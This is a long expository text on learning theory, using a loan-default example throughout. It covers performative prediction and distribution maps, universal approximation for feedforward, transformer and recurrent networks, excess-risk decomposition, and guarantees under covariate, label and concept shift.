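# Performance guarantees for learned models when their predictions change the data distribution

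## When does a model change the data it is judged on?

In supervised learning, an algorithm builds a predictor from past cases with known answers. Banks use it to estimate who will default on a loan, navigation services to estimate how long a drive will take, and physicists to tell electrons from protons. Most theoretical guarantees of a predictor's accuracy assume that it is used on cases from the same source as its training data, and that its predictions do not affect that source.

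The second half of that assumption is safe for a particle crossing a detector, but it often fails for borrowers and drivers, because people act on predictions. The economist Oskar Morgenstern recognized in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority sets off activity that alters the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea from his work to present-day machine learning, where a prediction's causal influence on its own target is called performativity.

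### A loan model and its risk

Suppose a bank holds records of n past borrowers. Each record has features x (income, existing debts, payment history) and an outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if she repaid. The model is a function that turns x into a forecast between 0 and 1, and θ stands for all its adjustable numbers. A loss function scores each forecast against the outcome. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the two, so a forecast of 0.10 has a loss of 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if she defaults.

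Risk is the expected loss on a stated distribution of features and outcomes. If 10% of a group of applicants with identical features default, the forecast 0.10 has a risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 on this group under squared loss. No forecast has a lower risk, because the average outcome minimizes it, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, their overview for physicists.

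In practice the bank does not know the distribution, so it cannot evaluate the risk it wants to minimize. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes this as the basic difficulty of the field. The usual solution is empirical risk minimization, which picks the θ with the smallest average loss on the n records. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the difference between the true risk and the average loss on the training records the generalization gap. To estimate this gap, the bank sets some records aside before training and measures the loss on them.

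All of this depends on the records being independent draws from one fixed distribution, and on future applicants coming from that same distribution, so that the records set aside can stand in for next year's applicants. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on, and it can have causes unrelated to the model. For example, the particle classifier that Duarte and colleagues describe trains on imperfect simulations of collisions, but the label it gives a proton doesn't change the traces the proton leaves in a detector.

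Suppose the bank now acts on its forecasts. It charges the group with forecast 0.10 a higher interest rate than before, and the larger instalments push the group's default rate to 15%. The model and loss function are unchanged, but the risk is now 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.81 = 0.13. Only 0.0025 of the increase comes from the forecast being five points too low. The rest arises because an outcome with probability 15% is harder to predict than one with probability 10%. A test on the old records would have estimated the risk at about 0.09, and a larger test set would only have brought the estimate closer to 0.09.

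### Three routes from a prediction to the data

A model changes the data it is judged on only if someone acts on its predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani, two economists who took up Morgenstern's problem in 1954, distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which cannot. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, therefore overstates the case when it says that performativity occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. If a bank computes default scores but never uses or shares them, the scores don't affect its borrowers. Predictions can affect the data through several channels, which differ in the part of the data they change. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five kinds of loop, but three broader channels are enough for the guarantees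 discussed here.

A prediction can change the outcome it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation service recommends a small cross-country road because it looks faster, but it stops being faster once enough drivers take the advice. Similarly, if drivers heed a forecast of congestion and stay away, the jam does not form. Such predictions are self-negating, meaning they push the outcome away from the forecast.

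Other predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning they make the predicted outcome more likely. The standard example is a loan, where a forecast of high default risk leads to a high interest rate, which raises the risk of default. Recommendations also tend to be self-fulfilling, because a platform prominently displays videos it expects a visitor to like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. Sometimes an institution wants its forecast to be wrong. For example, schools predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so they can help them, and if the help works, the prediction turns out wrong.

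Let q be a published probability and R(q) the probability of the outcome after q is published. R(q) rises with q when the prediction is self-fulfilling and falls when it is self-negating. Even when R is falling, a forecast can be correct if R(q) = q. The terms positive and negative feedback also appear in the literature, but Pagan and colleagues warn that some writers use them to mean amplifying and dampening, while others mean good and bad.

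Researchers call it outcome performativity when predictions change only the outcome. The mix of applicants or pupils stays the same, but the chance of default or graduation given their features changes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which develops a test for outcome performativity, models the outcome as binary, with a probability that depends on the person's features and the prediction they received.

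A model can change the features it is judged on when people know roughly what it rewards. Loan applicants, for instance, may open additional credit lines, which can improve a score without improving the ability to repay. Research on strategic classification models each applicant as weighing the benefit of a better score against the cost of altering the features. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) works out a simple version with a linear score and a cost that grows with the square of the change. The applicant moves a feature by θ/(2c), where θ is the model's weight on that feature and c scales the cost of changing it. With θ = 1 and c = 1 the shift is 0.5, and doubling c halves it.

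If changing their features is equally hard for all applicants, they all shift by the same amount. Their ranking stays the same, but some who were previously rejected now pass a fixed cut-off. If it is easier for some than for others, the ranking also becomes less accurate, since a good score then partly reflects how easily an applicant could obtain it. Neither label for predictions fits this route well, because nobody's probability of default has changed, yet the correlation that the model relied on has weakened. When an applicant really pays off debts, by contrast, her features and her chance of repaying improve together. Pagan and colleagues distinguish the two reactions but admit that much of the literature blurs them.

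**Data selection.** A prediction can also determine which cases are recorded. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and an employer learns about performance only from people it hired. Police patrols are the best-studied example. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B. They represent the crime records as an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

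If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols each receives depends on the starting balls and on luck. Starting from one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If the rates differ, for example if a visit finds crime with probability 10% in A and 11% in B, practically all patrols eventually go to B, with probability 1. Police presence does not affect crime in this model, so the runaway comes from the records alone.

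The extreme result assumes that officers discover every recorded incident themselves, but residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports reduce the runaway feedback but don't eliminate it. If their formula gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight, with the same rates of 10% and 11%, A receives 46.4% of patrols and has 47.6% of the crime. This distortion is small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate.

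Patrol forecasts make recorded crime match their predictions, since officers find crime where the forecast sends them. This makes them self-fulfilling in the records, but they may also be self-negating in practice, because a visible patrol can deter crime. Both can happen at once, and a model scored only on recorded incidents would then look accurate even as actual crime fell in the patrolled areas.

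### The distribution map, performative risk and sensitivity

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave all these cases a common form. Their device is the distribution map D(θ), a rule that assigns to every model θ the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying it. Standard theory corresponds to a map that returns the same distribution for every θ. The performative risk of a model is its risk on the distribution that it induces itself:

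PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model θ now affects both the forecasts and the data used to score them. A change in θ that improves the fit to today's data may also produce new data that the model fits worse or better.

Their coin example illustrates this. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model forecasts ½ + θX, and the outcome is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the strength of the real connection between feature and outcome, and ε is the strength of the reaction to the model. When both are 0.2 and an uninformative model with θ = 0 is deployed, the coin for X = +1 comes up 1 with probability 0.70. The best fit to these data is θ = 0.2, with a risk of 0.21. Deploying that model raises the coin's probability to 0.74 while the forecast remains 0.70, and the performative risk is 0.194.

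So the risk fell, although the forecasts went from exactly right to four points off. In the loan case the risk rose because the reaction moved the default rate from 10% to 15%, closer to an even chance, which made defaults harder to predict. The coin became easier to predict because its probability moved from 0.70 to 0.74, further from an even chance. A change in risk after deployment therefore does not measure how well the model fits its new data.

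Bounding such effects requires a measure of how far a distribution moves, usually the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth with total mass 1, the distance is the least work, mass times distance carried, needed to turn one pile into the other. For example, a coin with probability 0.10 has mass 0.90 at the value 0 and 0.10 at the value 1, while a coin with probability 0.15 has 0.85 and 0.15. Moving a mass of 0.05 from 0 to 1 turns the first coin into the second, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.05, the difference between the two probabilities. *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions* (2025) states the general formula for distributions on a line, the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which is also 0.05 for these coins.

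A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance and the right-hand side contains the ordinary Euclidean distance between the parameters. In the coin example, a step of 0.2 in θ moved the coin by 0.04, which is 0.2 × 0.2, so the ε in that example is the sensitivity of its map. With ε = 0 the data ignore the model and the standard theory applies unchanged.

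Mahrous and Di Pietro instead use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For two coins it agrees with Wasserstein-1, but in general it doesn't depend on how far the probability mass moves. If every applicant's income rose by one euro, the total variation could be large while the Wasserstein-1 distance was one euro. They compute the sensitivity of a small lending model by hand. The bank lends to everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, and receiving a loan changes the probability of default by λ. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants between its old and new positions, so the distribution changes most when many applicants score near the threshold. The sensitivity is λB, where B is the highest density of scores. With λ = 0.05 and B = 2, a shift of 0.1 in the threshold changes the decision for at most 20% of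 applicants and moves the distribution by at most 0.01.

The formalism simplifies in several ways. It lets the data depend on the exact parameters θ, which hardly any borrower knows. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it more realistic that people respond to the model's outputs, and some later work defines the map that way. The formalism also doesn't specify how long the reaction takes. Traffic may settle within hours of a new routing model, while applicants may need years to work out what a lender rewards. Finally, the map always assigns the same distribution to the same model, regardless of what happened before. The patrol urn violates this condition because its contents depend on every earlier patrol.

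### One deployment, repeated retraining, and models fed on their own output

The available guarantees also depend on how often the model is retrained on new data. In the simplest setting, the bank trains the model once on old records, drawn from some initial distribution, then deploys it and keeps it unchanged. The model is judged by its risk on D(θ), and no later step corrects the error caused by the change in distribution.

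Most institutions retrain their models by deploying one, collecting the data it induces, fitting the best model to those data and deploying again. Perdomo and colleagues call this cycle repeated risk minimization. Each new model is the best one for the data its predecessor produced, but deploying it changes the data again. Whether the cycle converges depends partly on ε. It also matters whose data the institution collects. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reaction of the people in the sample, such as an app's existing users, from that of the whole population of potential users. In the worst case they analyse, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the population does the opposite.

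A model can also change its data without anyone reacting to its predictions, if those predictions become part of the data. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand may use that forecast as an input when it forecasts the day after, so an early error affects every later forecast. A text generator may be trained on web pages that an earlier version of it wrote.

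## What does universal approximation guarantee?

When the model's predictions don't affect the data, the bank is trying to learn one fixed function, the true probability of default for each set of features. Some models cannot represent that function, however many records the bank collects. A linear score, for example, cannot represent a risk that falls with age and later rises again. The universal approximation theorem rules out this limitation for sufficiently large neural networks.

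A neural network combines many simple units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the threshold, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function. A network with one hidden layer of m units adds up their outputs, each with its own weight:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + αₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Here x is a list of d features, wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and threshold of unit j, and αⱼ is that unit's weight in the final sum. This section needs only two activation functions. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, t), so it returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

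### The theorem and its quantifiers

Let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs. For every continuous function f on K and every tolerance η > 0, there are a number of units m and a choice of weights such that

|G(x) − f(x)| < η for every x in K.

The theorem fixes the function f and the error tolerance before the network is chosen. The network may depend on both, so no single network is close to all functions. A bank that wants to halve its error may need a different, larger network. The theorem also keeps f the same whichever network the bank picks.

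Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for inputs in the unit cube and any continuous σ that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. He put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, extended the result to all Borel measurable functions, a much larger class that includes functions with jumps. A continuous network cannot match a function closely at every point near a jump, so for this class a close approximation may have large errors, but only on a set of inputs with small probability.

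The ReLU is unbounded, so neither result covers it directly. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) determined which activation functions work in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. If σ is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval, the theorem holds exactly when σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because their degree limits what the network can produce. For example, any sum of units with a σ of degree 3 is a polynomial of degree at most 3. The thresholds are also necessary. Without them, units with σ(t) = sin t produce only odd functions, those with f(−x) = −f(x), and no sum of these closely approximates cos x on the interval from −1 to 1.

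### Building a curve out of steps and ramps

Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and does not construct a network. Suppose sums of sigmoid units could not get close to every continuous function on the cube. By functional analysis, there would then be a nonzero weighting of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, under which every unit averages to zero. As a unit's weights grow, it approaches a step function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The weighting would therefore total zero on every part of the cube that a plane cuts off, and Cybenko shows that only the zero weighting does so.

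In one dimension, the approximation can be built directly from bumps. With the logistic sigmoid, σ(1000(x − 0.3)) is almost a step, rising from 0.007 at x = 0.295 to 0.993 at x = 0.305. Subtracting a second step at 0.4 leaves a bump that is close to 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and close to 0 elsewhere. The approximation to f is a sum of such bumps, with K divided into short intervals and the bump on each scaled to the height of f there. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval varies little over a short enough piece, so the sum stays close to f. ReLUs also work, because the difference of two shifted ReLUs is a ramp that climbs to a fixed height and stays there, and the difference of two such ramps is a bump.

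Often ReLUs need no bumps at all. Suppose the true probability of default is x², where x is the share of income that goes to existing debts, between 0 and 1. The network

G(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.4) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.8)

connects the points of the curve at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 by straight lines. It is exact at those points and furthest off halfway between them. At x = 0.5, for instance, it gives 0.26 where the true value is 0.25. So five units keep the error at or below 0.01 on the whole interval. Fifty units bring it down to 0.0001, because the error shrinks with the square of the spacing. Flat steps are less economical, and with intervals of equal width it takes 100 of them, hence 99 sigmoids and a constant, to get within 0.01.

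Leshno and colleagues use a different argument for smooth activation functions. They subtract two units whose weights differ by a tiny amount h and divide by h, which approximates the derivative of the unit with respect to its weight. Repeating this yields x, x², x³ and so on, and Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that sums of these powers can approximate any continuous function on an interval. The argument fails for a polynomial σ because the derivatives beyond its degree are all zero. The argument also shows that an approximating network can be impractical. With h = 0.001, the network subtracts nearly equal numbers and multiplies the difference by 1,000 to get x, and by a million to get x².

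When there are several features, Leshno and colleagues first approximate f by a sum of functions that each vary in only one direction, such as a function of income minus half of debts. They then build each of these functions from units, as in the one-dimensional case. They suspect the first stage is harder.

### Units, training and inputs outside K

The theorem does not give the number of units needed. A grid of bumps with ten intervals per feature has 10 cells for one feature, 100 for two and 10²⁰ for the twenty features of a modest loan application. Cybenko already suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". This growth is not limited to grids. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that the size needed for a given accuracy in general grows exponentially with the number of features,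 which is known as the curse of dimensionality.

A smoother f needs fewer units, but the estimated number still grows exponentially with the number of features, d. If f has s bounded derivatives, the standard estimate is on the order of (1/η)^(d/s) units. With s = 2 and η = 0.1, this is about 3 units for one feature, about 300 for five and 10 billion for twenty.

Andrew Barron identified a class of functions for which this growth does not occur. A function can be written as a mixture of waves, and Barron's condition is that the average frequency in the mixture, weighted by the strength of each wave, is a finite number C. A network with m units can then reach a root-mean-square error of the order of C/√m, whatever the number of features. If C is 1, about 100 units give an error near 0.1 and about 10,000 give an error near 0.01, up to a constant factor. This is because such a function is an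 average over infinitely many possible units, and the average of m random draws from them differs from the full average by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m. However, for many ordinary functions C itself grows exponentially with the number of features. The bound also applies only to an average error over the inputs, so the error can still be large at some of them.

These rates are also why universality is a poor basis for choosing between types of network. Jiang and colleagues point out that two types can both be universal and still suit very different functions.

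The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make this their first objection to people who cite the theorem as evidence that a large enough network could reproduce human intelligence. The objection doesn't depend on their much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss on the records, and it can get stuck. Suppose all five units in the debt example start out as ReLU(x − 1.2). Every applicant has x between 0 and 1, so every unit returns zero for every record. Small changes to the weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves them where they are, even though a good network with five units exists. In practice, engineers use many more units than necessary and start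 from random weights. Experience shows that this makes such failures much rarer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee does not extend outside K. For example, an applicant whose debt payments are 1.5 times her income has x = 1.5, and the network with five units returns 1.9 for her, which is not a valid probability. Restricting outputs to the range from 0 to 1 would only hide the problem, because the construction does not make the network approximate f beyond x = 1. One can choose a larger K in advance by using more units, but K must still be bounded.

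### Transformers and recurrent networks

The classical theorem concerns inputs with a fixed number of features, whereas text and sensor readings arrive as sequences. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes all positions of a sequence together and uses attention to combine information from different positions. Jiang and colleagues describe a universal approximation theorem for transformers that covers continuous functions from sequences to sequences if the inputs are bounded and the sequence length is fixed. With the length fixed, a sequence of 1,000 items with 10 numbers each is in effect one input with 10,000 features.

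The proof needs position encodings, which are markers added to the input to distinguish positions. Without them, reordering the input would only reorder the output, so a transformer would give each word the same output in "the bank sued the borrower" as in "the borrower sued the bank". The construction first uses attention layers to give every position a value that identifies the whole sequence. Further layers then map each value to the desired output, like a lookup table. Jiang and colleagues doubt that trained transformers work this way, and note that networks made only of attention layers, like the first part of the construction, quickly degenerate.

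Universal approximation is also possible when the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models* (Petrov, Lamb et al., 2024) constructs networks that read a query followed by a prompt listing the cells of a grid and the target function's value in each. The network finds the cell that contains the query and returns its value. A longer prompt can describe a finer grid, which improves the approximation. For transformers, the paper cites an earlier bound under which a prompt whose length is of the order of (1/η)^(10 + 14d + 4d²) is enough. With one feature (d = 1) and η = 0.1, that is 10²⁸ items. This is only an upper bound, so shorter prompts may be enough, but the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice.

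A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates an internal state that must hold whatever it needs from the past. Bishop and Bonilla (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters*, study networks that estimate a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from a stream of noisy measurements. They prove that for any number of steps T and any tolerance, some network comes within that tolerance of the best possible estimates, on average over the T steps. In their proof, the state stores all measurements so far, so the network grows with T. To get a bound that holds for all time with one network, they assume that the starting point of the best estimator matters less over time, meaning that the expected gap between estimates from two different starting values eventually shrinks exponentially. Without such an assumption, small errors can build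 up from step to step.

State-space models, which are related to recurrent networks but faster, have similar limits. Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, prove universality on sequences of length T using five layers and a number of units proportional to T. For targets that treat all points in time alike, they give a second construction whose number of units does not explicitly depend on T. They also prove that the influence of an early input on a stable model of this kind fades exponentially, so approximating a relationship that depends on the distant past can require a very large model. Jiang and colleagues report an estimate for linear recurrent networks when the influence of the past fades slowly, as a power of time, at a rate set by a parameter ω. The estimated number of units is on the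 order of (1/η)^(1/ω), so with η = 0.1 it rises from 100 at ω = 0.5 to 10 billion at ω = 0.1. They add that a better construction might need fewer.

### What a sample of n records adds

So far f has been a known function, but the bank has only its n records, drawn independently from a distribution P. The Bayes risk of P is the lowest risk any function can reach on it, and this remaining risk is due to noise. In the debt example, if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Bayes risk under squared loss is the average of x²(1 − x²), which is about 0.133.

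The excess risk of a model is its risk minus the Bayes risk. Under squared loss it equals the average squared difference between the model's forecast and the true probability. For a network with m units it splits into three parts, which add up to the whole:

| Part | Difference between two risks on P | What usually reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The best network with m units, minus the Bayes risk | More units |
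| Estimation error | The network that fits the n records best, minus the best network with m units | More records or fewer units |
| Optimization error | The network that training produces, minus the network that fits the n records best | Better training |

Universal approximation concerns only the first row. If some network is within η of the true probability on all of K and every applicant lies in K, the approximation error is at most η². For the five ReLUs this bound is 0.0001, which is negligible next to the noise of 0.133. The optimization error can be negative, because a network that fits the records slightly less closely sometimes has a lower risk on P.

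The estimation error calls for a different kind of theorem. For a single model chosen before seeing the records, the average loss on n records is close to the risk by the law of large numbers. Training, however, selects the model that looks best on those very records, and with enough candidates one of them will look good by luck. The remedy is uniform convergence, a bound on the generalization gap that holds for all candidates at once. For N candidate models and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap for every one of them is at most

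B = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap for one model, and from adding up the N probabilities of failure.

The network with five ReLUs has 15 adjustable numbers. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2⁴⁸⁰ candidates. Suppose the bank limits forecasts to between 0 and 1, so that the squared loss stays in range, and sets δ = 0.05. With 10,000 records, B is 0.13, compared with 0.014 for one model chosen in advance. With a million records, B falls to 0.013. The estimation error is at most 2B, because the best-fitting network's risk is at most its average loss plus B, and its average loss is no higher than that of the best network in the class. That network's average loss is at most its own risk plus B. So the bank can be 95% confident that the best-fitting network's risk is within 0.26 of the lowest in the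 class with 10,000 records, and within 0.026 with a million.

This bound is useless for large networks. With a million adjustable numbers and 10,000 records, B is about 33, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Bringing B down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion records, yet networks of that size often predict well after training on far fewer. Theorists have found sharper bounds by measuring the effective variety of a class instead of counting its members, but the simple count is enough to show the trade-off. Adding units reduces the approximation error but raises the bound on the estimation error.

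### Consistency for every distribution, a rate for none

Both errors tend to zero if the number of units in the network grows without limit as n increases, but slowly enough compared with n. If the weights are suitably limited and training finds the best fit, this method is universally consistent, which means that for every distribution P, its risk tends to the Bayes risk of P as n grows. The true probability need not be continuous, because the network only has to approximate it on average over P.

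Methods much simpler than neural networks can also be universally consistent. Charles Stone proved the first result of this kind in 1977 for the k-nearest-neighbor method, which forecasts an applicant's risk as the default rate among the k most similar past borrowers. The method is universally consistent if k grows without limit while k/n tends to zero, where n is the number of past borrowers on record. For example, k could be the square root of n, so a bank with 10,000 records would average over the 100 nearest borrowers.

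The guarantee also doesn't specify how many records the bank needs. For any given P and tolerance, some number is enough, but that number depends on P, which the bank doesn't know. A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method can avoid this. Suppose there are 2,000 equally common types of applicant, and a separate coin toss decided whether each type defaults. A lender with 1,000 records has seen at most half of the types. For the others, any yes-or-no prediction is wrong with probability ½, so the expected share of wrong predictions is at least ¼. This is an average over all possible results of the coin tosses, so the method must do at least that badly on at least one assignment of defaults to types. Yet once the assignment is fixed, an applicant's type fully determines whether they default, so the best rule makes no errors.

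More records would solve that case, but doubling the number of types again would recreate the problem. In a stronger form of the theorem, P does not depend on n. For any learning method and any sequence of error levels that starts small enough and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a single P with a Bayes risk of zero on which the method's expected error stays at or above the sequence for every n. So a method can be universally consistent, but no rate of convergence holds for all P.

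The bound B holds for every P, but it does not contradict this, because it compares the bank's network only with the best one in a fixed class. The distance from that class to the Bayes risk can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the class grows. Guaranteeing a rate requires an assumption about f. For example, if the true probability has two bounded derivatives, the best achievable excess risk under squared loss with d features falls like n^(−4/(4 + d)), up to constants. Halving that excess risk takes about 2.4 times as many records with one feature and 64 times as many with twenty.

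### Error at every point and error on average

The approximation theorem bounds the error at every point of K, including inputs no applicant has ever had, whereas records from P can bound only the average error over P. Hornik (1991) covers both uniform approximation over compact input sets and approximation on average under an input measure, which describes how often each input occurs. Uniform approximation on K implies approximation on average under every distribution on K, but the reverse does not hold. The same difference arises in classification, where Cybenko proved that a network can make the total volume of misclassified points as small as desired, but remarked that this does not guarantee where those points are.

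If the bank's model in the debt example has an excess risk of 0.0025, its forecasts can be off by 0.5 or more for at most 1% of applicants, because 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. We can't tell from the excess risk which applicants these are. They might be scattered across all levels of debt, or be everyone with x above 0.9, if such people rarely apply. In the second case, the forecasts would be badly wrong for heavily indebted borrowers, but the risk measured on fresh records from P would still be low. If these borrowers' share of applicants rose from 1% to 30% while the probability of default at each x stayed the same, their contribution to the excess risk would rise from 0.0025 to 0.075. A network within 0.01 of the true probability at every point of K would still have an excess risk of at most 0.0001 after this change.

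## What survives when the data shift for outside reasons?

Heavily indebted borrowers could rise from 1% to 30% of the bank's applicants for reasons unrelated to its model, such as a rival lender closing. Such a shift is easier to analyse than one the model causes, because the new distribution is the same whichever model the bank deploys. How much of the old guarantee survives depends on which part of the distribution changed.

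### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the rule that links features to outcomes stays the same. The rival's closure is an example if applicants with a given share of debt are as likely to default as before.

In label shift, the share of each outcome changes, but people with the same outcome have the same mix of features as before. During a flu epidemic, more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu causes its usual symptoms. The probability of flu given the symptoms rises, and the clinic can correct its forecasts with one number. If the share of patients with flu goes from 10% to 20%, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Every patient's odds rise by the same factor, so a forecast of 0.10 should become 0.20 and a forecast of 0.50 should become 0.69. The clinic can estimate the new share before any test results arrive,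 using the fraction of patients its model flags. If the model flags 70% of patients with flu and 20% of the others, it flags 25% of all patients when 10% have flu and 30% when 20% do.

In concept shift, also known as posterior drift, the rule itself changes. For example, a central bank might raise interest rates, causing people with variable-rate loans to default more often at every level of debt. If the probability of default at x = 0.5 rises from 0.25 to 0.35, a model that was exactly right before the change now has an excess risk of 0.01 for these borrowers. The old records contain no information about the change.

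### A limit on the density ratio

Under covariate shift, a guarantee carries over if the new applicants are not too different from the old ones. Let p(x) be the old density of the features, p′(x) the new one, and e(x) the squared difference between the model's forecast and the true probability at x. The excess risk is the average of e. Suppose that p′(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every x. Since e is never negative,

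∫ e(x) p′(x) dx ≤ M ∫ e(x) p(x) dx,

so the excess risk grows at most M-fold. The same e appears on both sides, so the argument needs the true probability at each x to stay fixed. For the heavily indebted borrowers M is 30, and the excess risk does grow 30-fold if all of the model's error lies in their group. The noise can change too. In the debt example, the Bayes risk is about 0.01 for applicants with x = 0.1 and 0.25 for those with x = 0.7, so even a perfect model does worse when more people apply with x near 0.7.

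No finite M exists if some new applicants come from a region where there were no old ones. Suppose the bank's past borrowers were spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 0.6, and its network approximates the true probability x² by straight lines joining its values at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average squared error for these borrowers is about 0.00005. The bank then takes over a lender whose customers are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The network extends its last line beyond 0.6, so at x = 0.9 it gives 0.66 instead of the true probability of 0.81. The average squared error for the new customers is 0.026, about 480 times the old one.

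The forecast could be much worse. Adding the unit −5·ReLU(x − 0.6) to the network changes no forecast for the past borrowers, so the bank can't use the old records to choose between the two networks. But the extra unit makes the output at x = 0.9 negative, and the bank would then forecast a default probability of zero.

### Reweighting the old records

Where the old and new applicants overlap, the bank can use its old records to train a model for the new distribution. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each record by w(x) = p′(x)/p(x). Because w(x)p(x) = p′(x), the expected weighted loss on the old distribution equals the risk on the new one.

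Reweighting the records increases the variance of the estimate. Suppose 100 of the bank's 10,000 records describe heavily indebted borrowers, who now make up 30% of applicants. Each of these records gets a weight of 30, and each of the others gets about 0.71. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by the average squared weight, here 9.5, so the 10,000 records are about as informative as 1,050 equally weighted ones. If the group had only 10 records, they would still carry 30% of the total weight, and the effective number of records would drop to about 110. One more default among those ten people would then raise the estimated default rate of all new applicants by three percentage points.

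*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee that includes this cost. Under covariate shift, the guarantee bounds the gap between an importance-weighted classifier and the best classifier for the new distribution. The bound depends on the number of old records, the complexity of the classifier and the Rényi divergence between the distributions. One form of this divergence is the logarithm of the average squared weight.

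The bank must also learn how the new applicants differ from the old ones, which can take a great many samples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the number needed can grow without limit as the input domain gets larger, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate. In some settings, though, most of these samples can be new applicants whose outcomes are still unknown, which are easier to collect because the bank doesn't have to wait to see who repays.

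### When the rule may change as well

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not require the rule to stay the same. It concerns yes-or-no classifiers, whose error is the share of cases they get wrong. For every classifier h in a class H,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + Δ + J.

Δ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on the old distribution and how often they disagree on the new one. J is the joint error, the lowest sum of errors on the old and new distributions that a single classifier in H can reach.

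The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that reaches J. On the new distribution, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, and the frequency of disagreement is at most Δ higher than on the old distribution. On the old distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the frequency of disagreement is at most the sum of their old errors. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus Δ plus the old and new errors of h*, which sum to J.

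Suppose the bank predicts default whenever x exceeds some threshold. Two thresholds give different predictions only for the applicants between them, so Δ is the largest difference between the old and new share of applicants in any one interval. Suppose also that the old applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while three quarters of the new ones are spread evenly above 0.5 and the rest evenly below. Then Δ is 0.25. For a classifier with an old error of 0.04 and a joint error of 0.06, the new error is at most 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.35.

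Total variation can be much larger than Δ because it covers every possible event, not only intervals. Δ is also easier to estimate, because the bank needs only the features. The bank looks for the interval that best separates new applicants from old ones, then subtracts the two misclassification rates from 1. In the example, the best rule labels everyone above 0.5 as new, which misclassifies 50% of old applicants and 25% of new ones, so Δ is again 0.25. For 95% confidence, the theorem adds a margin of about 0.19 with 10,000 applicants from each distribution, or 0.02 with a million.

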